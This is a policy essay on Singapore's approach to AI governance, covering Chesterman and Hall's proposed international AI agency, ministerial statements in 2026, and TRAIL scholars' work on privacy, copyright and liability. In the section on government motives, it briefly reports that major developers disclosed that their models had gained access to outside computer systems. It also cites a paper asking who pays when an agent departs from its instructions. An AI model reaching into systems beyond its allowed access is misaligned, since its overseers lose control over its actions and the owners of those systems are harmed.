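Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for the United States and China at present. Washington prefers to shield its industry from regulation. Beijing can't accept outside access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

In 2021 Chesterman answered a similar doubt about autonomous weapons by pointing out that states had given up chemical, biological and blinding weapons when the same limits applied to their rivals. But such limits are much less attractive if neither side can check on the other, and according to Chatham House, China refuses such checks.

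In 2026 Chesterman and Hall instead proposed starting without the two powers. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies could begin the work and build legitimacy over time. They list Singapore among the countries with the interest and capacity to help, along with Britain, France, India and Japan.

This gets around the veto but gives up Chesterman's earlier insistence on including the dominant players. In 2021 he criticised the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD, because it seemed designed to exclude China and risked splitting the world into two approaches. As late as August 2025 he told APIEx that a regime without one of the dominant players was possible but "definitely not desirable". He may have decided that a partial agency is better than none, which is reasonable. But the leading developers are in the two countries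 that might stay out, so the coalition could agree on excellent tests and still depend on those companies to submit to them.

Chesterman and Hall would include companies in the conversation without letting them control it. This addresses who takes part, but not the incentive problem Chesterman himself identified, because a company that gains from releasing a model early would still gain from doing so.

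Nabil objects to the agency's design in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, arguing that AI raises such different problems in different fields that a single agency is unlikely to handle them well, and that the UN should update its existing institutions. The objection is weak against the 2021 proposal, because the agency would deal with only a few red lines. It is stronger against the 2026 version, which gives the agency less power but more jobs, including helping the world share AI's benefits.

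A UN body also needs agreement among many governments. Philippe Metzger, the head of a standards organisation, complained in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* (Tech Policy Press) that consensus had become much harder to reach. Chesterman and Hall agree that waiting for unanimity would lead to paralysis, which is another reason they want to start with a coalition.

### The government in September 2026

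In January 2025 Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told an audience in Davos that the country applied a "very light touch" to AI regulation, according to *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Twenty months later, ministers sounded quite different.

On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post. Lee reports that she pointed to the thousands of standards and regulations that cover how companies build and service aircraft and how airports and airspace operate. Without them, she argued, neither passengers nor crew would board. She said AI would need "similar set-ups" in time, and listed work Singapore was already doing: AI Verify, the AI Safety Institute, the Model Frameworks and international research meetings. She gave no date for compulsory rules and announced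 no bill.

The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, spoke at the UN General Assembly nine days later. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan wanted countries to "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad principles and creates institutions, usually leaving detailed obligations for later. The UN's 1992 climate convention, for example, gave rich countries binding emission targets only through the Kyoto Protocol five years later.

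Balakrishnan added that the world might need an international institution to do for AI some of what the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union do in their fields. He called for rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems can do. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) also called this a proposal, but "explore all options" commits Singapore to less than the two headlines suggest.

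Singapore went further that week by joining a declaration led by Finland and Norway, which more than 20 countries and the European Union signed. According to Garekar, it calls for binding international oversight of the most advanced models by governments, in place of self-regulation by companies. The declaration is not a treaty and does not bind its signatories, but it supports much stricter regulation than a very light touch.

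The ministers and Chesterman now agree on a good deal. They want humans to stay in control, testing standards to be shared, and all countries to have a say. Both sides use the IAEA as an example. Balakrishnan said it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, and Chesterman and Hall don't ask for one.

Chesterman and the government differ most on timing. Chesterman and Hall want a blueprint for the agency now and would start with whoever is willing. Balakrishnan also said cooperation must begin now, but wanted new institutions "if necessary". Teo placed the aviation-style regime in the future, without giving a date.

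It is less clear whether Chesterman or the government wants more binding rules. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, so a regime that really resembled aviation's would be stricter than the agency Chesterman and Hall propose. They want a fairly weak institution soon, while the government has spoken warmly of stronger ones later. Within Singapore, the government still relies mainly on voluntary guidance, and the review of stronger safeguards it disclosed in October had not produced a binding rule when it was announced. Chesterman would already accept some new domestic law, at least on human control and transparency.

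Singapore isn't necessarily inconsistent in wanting binding rules abroad and voluntary ones at home. Foreign companies build most of the models that worry its ministers, and a small country that acted alone might just lose investment. Chesterman gave much the same reason for small states' caution. But it doesn't explain why Singapore couldn't require more of the banks, hospitals and employers that use AI within its borders.

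The similarity between the two positions doesn't show that Chesterman influenced the government. His article with Hall appeared in Singapore's main English-language newspaper less than three months before Balakrishnan's speech, and officials may well have read it. But the UN secretary-general and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both endorsed the IAEA comparison by 2023, and Turkey's president similarly called for an international legal framework at the same General Assembly. Ministers also had more immediate reasons to speak. Lee notes that between July and September OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained access to outside computer systems. Officials could also have influenced Chesterman, who thanks Yeong Zee Kin, the PDPC official who spoke at TRAIL's launch, for comments on a draft of his 2021 paper.

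## What TRAIL's scholars say about existing law and liability

Chesterman and the government both rely on existing law to deal with most harm from AI. Scholars at TRAIL study how well particular parts of that law work, such as copyright and contract, but few write about Singapore's AI policy itself.

### What TRAIL publishes

About half of TRAIL's output is on intellectual property. TRAIL's review of 2025 lists 21 works by its fellows, and by a rough count 11 of them concern copyright, trade marks or fashion. Only three are mainly about governing AI, two of them on disinformation and one, by Daryl Lim, on national models of regulation. One article, on minority shareholders, concerns private law, and no entry is mainly about data protection. The list in TRAIL's *Year in Review 2024* (2024) has more on AI regulation, but nearly half of its 23 entries are on intellectual property.

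The broadest work on Singapore is the second edition of *Law and Technology in Singapore* (2025), which Chesterman co-edited. It covers how technology, now including AI, affects different areas of Singapore law, along with likely problems and solutions. That approach suits Singapore because the country has no general AI statute, and lawyers have to look for the rules on AI in many places.

None of the summaries in either list mentions the Model Framework or AI Verify. The closest is an article by Chesterman, Hahn and two co-authors on how AI principles spread among companies and governments. TRAIL's online bulletin published a detailed account of both in May 2024, but lawyers at the firm Allen & Gledhill wrote it. Lai, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)*, called Singapore's system one of the most developed in the world.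 They added that its purpose was to promote quality and trust in AI models, not to check compliance or give the government information. Four law firms contribute to the bulletin, according to TRAIL's *Year in Review 2023* (2023).

TRAIL has no single position on AI. Its fellows write under their own names and disagree with one another. David Tan thinks generative AI can benefit fashion designers and small businesses. Daryl Lim argues that the AI economy repeats colonial patterns, because it turns human expression into products while marginalising the people who created it.

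The 2024 and 2025 reviews also list no response by the centre to a government consultation. The consultation closest to its expertise, *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026), came later and closed on 22 October. In it, the law ministry (MinLaw) and the intellectual property office (IPOS) asked who should be responsible when AI output infringes copyright. Individual scholars do contribute to law reform. The Singapore Academy of Law, a body for the legal profession, thanked an NUS Law academic, among others, in *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI* (2026), but noted that taking part in its discussions did not mean endorsing the report.

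### Data that leaks from federated learning

In *Federated Learning – Panacea or Puff?* (2019), one of TRAIL's first papers, Daniel Seng and Reza Shokri, a computer scientist at NUS, warned against relying on technology to protect privacy. A company training a model on many people's data normally copies the data to one place. In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's numbers to a central server, which combines them. According to TRAIL, the method's supporters included Google and PDPC.

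The changes depend on the data, so they can reveal it. A simple text model may hold a separate set of numbers for each word. If a phone trains that model on one message, only the numbers for the words in the message change. If the numbers for "insulin" change, whoever runs the server learns something about the phone's owner.

The finished model can also leak information about its training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so someone who has a patient's blood test results may be able to work out whether those results were in a cancer clinic's training data.

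Seng and Shokri also argued that aggregated, pseudonymised or anonymised data, which data protection rules allow companies to use, can still expose individuals. They concluded that federated learning can't replace strong data protection law.

Later work supports the technical part of this argument. *AI and federated learning*, a page from the law firm HLC, warns that locally trained models may still contain personal data. Adding random noise to the model updates is one defence, but *Privacy in machine learning*, a set of course notes, explains that more noise can make the model less accurate. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), says federated learning does reduce risk because the raw data stays where it is.

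*Federated Learning*, a working paper listed by Maastricht University, makes the more contested legal argument that federated learning falls largely outside data protection law, including Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act. That depends on whether anyone can identify a person from the model or the updates sent to it, which in Europe requires a case-by-case assessment. If the paper is right, a company could avoid most of its data protection duties while personal information still leaked, which would be a reason to strengthen the law.

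Seng and Shokri were defending general data protection law, not asking for an AI statute, so their argument is compatible with Singapore's light-touch approach, provided that the general law is strong. But that law has significant exceptions. Lai and colleagues explain that companies can use personal data without consent to develop AI that improves their products, or for research with a public benefit. PDPC still advises them to use as little identifiable data as possible.

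### Statutes that already apply to AI output

In March 2025, David Tan gave a talk to lawyers on whether Singapore needs more law on AI output. He surveyed existing statutes, including the Copyright Act, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act and the Protection from Harassment Act.

Several of these laws can apply to the same material. Suppose someone uses AI to make a video of a restaurant owner poisoning customers. If the video copies a film scene, the studio may have a copyright claim. If it spreads a falsehood that harms the public interest, a minister can order a correction. The owner may also be able to get a court order under the harassment act.

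According to TRAIL, Tan concluded that reining in AI would require copyright law together with other civil and criminal sanctions. This is close to the government's view that existing law covers many harms. But these statutes mostly apply after someone has made or published harmful material, and they do little to make a developer test a model before releasing it.

In a 2025 article, Tan and Huijuan Peng considered reforms to copyright law because it lacks clear criteria for authorship and leaves a risk of infringement in both AI training and AI output.

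Existing law can also reduce a developer's liability. Singapore legislated early on AI training, largely in favour of developers. Since 2021 the Copyright Act has let them copy works for "computational data analysis". MinLaw and IPOS say that this covers generative AI and commercial use, and that a contract cannot take the right away. Developers must have lawful access to the works, so they can't bypass a paywall, and the exception doesn't protect infringing output.

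### Daryl Lim on Singapore's model

Daryl Lim puts more weight on safeguards before harm occurs. His *Determinants of Socially Responsible AI Governance* (2025) compares America's market-driven approach, the European Union's rights-based model, China's command economy and Singapore's "soft law framework". He judges AI governance by justice, equity and the rule of law. He worries that biased data can entrench inequality and that companies can use trade secrets to hide this from outsiders.

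Lim proposes transparency, equity audits (checks on whether a system treats groups unfairly) and rules that vary with risk. He also thinks regulation should not stifle technology. In the abstract, he presents Singapore's soft law as one way to balance innovation and safeguards, without ranking it against the other three.

Singapore has the tools to do what Lim proposes, but it does not require companies to use them. AI Verify's fairness test, for example, is a kind of voluntary equity audit. Requiring lenders or employers to run such a test would be a fairly small step towards what he wants.

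### Who pays when a tested system causes harm

Private law, which includes contract and negligence, mainly determines who pays when AI causes harm despite testing. *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), edited by Ernest Lim and Phillip Morgan, examines whether this law is adequate for AI and how it might need to change. TRAIL reports that contributors at the book's launch spoke on subjects including self-driving cars, consumer law and the law of agency, which governs when one party can act for another.

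Suppose a hospital buys software that reads brain scans and has done well in a robustness test. It misses a bleed, the doctor accepts the result and the patient is left disabled. The patient has no contract with the developer, so a claim against it would probably be for negligence. The patient would have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury.

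Fault is hard to prove because even a carefully built model makes some mistakes. A developer could use good test results as evidence of care, and might look careless if it skipped a common test. Courts could therefore give voluntary tests some legal force, although passing one wouldn't guarantee a defence.

Causation is also difficult to establish. The doctor might have missed the bleed even without the software, or treatment might have failed anyway. The developer, the hospital and the doctor can blame one another. At TRAIL's 2025 conference, Shyamkrishna Balganesh of Columbia Law School discussed a related problem he calls "artificial causation". If a chatbot responds to a prompt with a defamatory falsehood, it is unclear whether the user, the system or someone else is responsible.

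The company often holds the evidence. Stephen Mason, a visiting professor at NUS Law, told a TRAIL seminar in September 2025 that courts in England and Wales presume computers to be reliable, so the other side must prove otherwise. In the Post Office scandal, misplaced trust in the Horizon accounting software contributed to wrongful convictions. Mason proposed that the parties first agree on the undisputed facts, then resolve the rest through technical disclosure and expert evidence. He acknowledged that experts are scarce and expensive.

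In 2017 a software fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them, and the trader that had profited, B2C2, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract. Seng disagreed with part of the decision in a commentary that the Supreme Court had invited. According to TRAIL, he argued that the mistake concerned the price, a material term of the contract, and that stock markets cancel erroneous trades.

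The case is decent evidence for the government's approach, because the judges settled a new kind of dispute with ordinary contract law. But they relied on what the programmer knew, since the software always responded to the same inputs in the same way. That reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent whose developer can't predict what it will do. Seng thought the software's predictability was largely irrelevant, so his approach might be easier to apply to agents.

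### Is existing law enough?

Lim How Khang, a law and computer science academic at SMU, defends the current arrangement in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, arguing that enforceable existing laws, targeted new ones and measurable testing can keep the digital economy safe without a general AI law. Chambers' practitioners' guide, *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), similarly states that contract and tort law still apply when AI causes harm.

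Existing laws do apply, but that doesn't help a victim who can't prove the case. Chesterman's suggestion of compulsory insurance would ensure that a liable company could pay, but it wouldn't help the victim prove that the company was liable. Duties to keep and disclose records would help more. For a few high-risk uses, the law could also require the company to prove that it took care. Both changes could be made without a general AI statute.

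The government generally favours relying on existing law, but it is less certain about liability. On 20 May 2026, the day it revised its framework for agents, IMDA issued a discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). IMDA called it an open question whether accountability changes as agents become more autonomous, and asked who bears the loss if an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards. The working group behind the paper included academics, though not necessarily TRAIL fellows. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) notes that the paper makes no specific policy recommendations. Access Partnership, a consultancy, read the paper as an audit of where existing law works, where it struggles and where it is likely to fail.

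According to *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Protection in Singapore*, an official explainer, users, developers and deployers could all be liable for AI output that infringes copyright, but Singapore's courts have yet to decide such a case.

In 2025, the TRAIL fellow Taorui Guan and Yang Lin proposed protecting companies from copyright liability if they met duties suited to their role. Data suppliers would disclose their sources, developers would limit how much a model memorises, and deployers would filter output and handle complaints. A public office would certify and audit the companies. The proposal is for American law, but other countries could adapt it, according to TRAIL's summary. In Singapore, a similar scheme could give companies a much stronger reason to take tests like AI Verify's. Its main drawback is that someone harmed by a certified company might get no compensation.

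TRAIL's December conference on AI governance and liability has not yet taken place. The organisers start from the view that safeguards can fail, so the law has to provide remedies. The accepted papers include one by Nancy Kim on liability for AI agents and "adhesive terms", the standard terms that customers must take or leave. Only three have a TRAIL fellow as an author, so the programme is a poor guide to what the centre's own scholars think.
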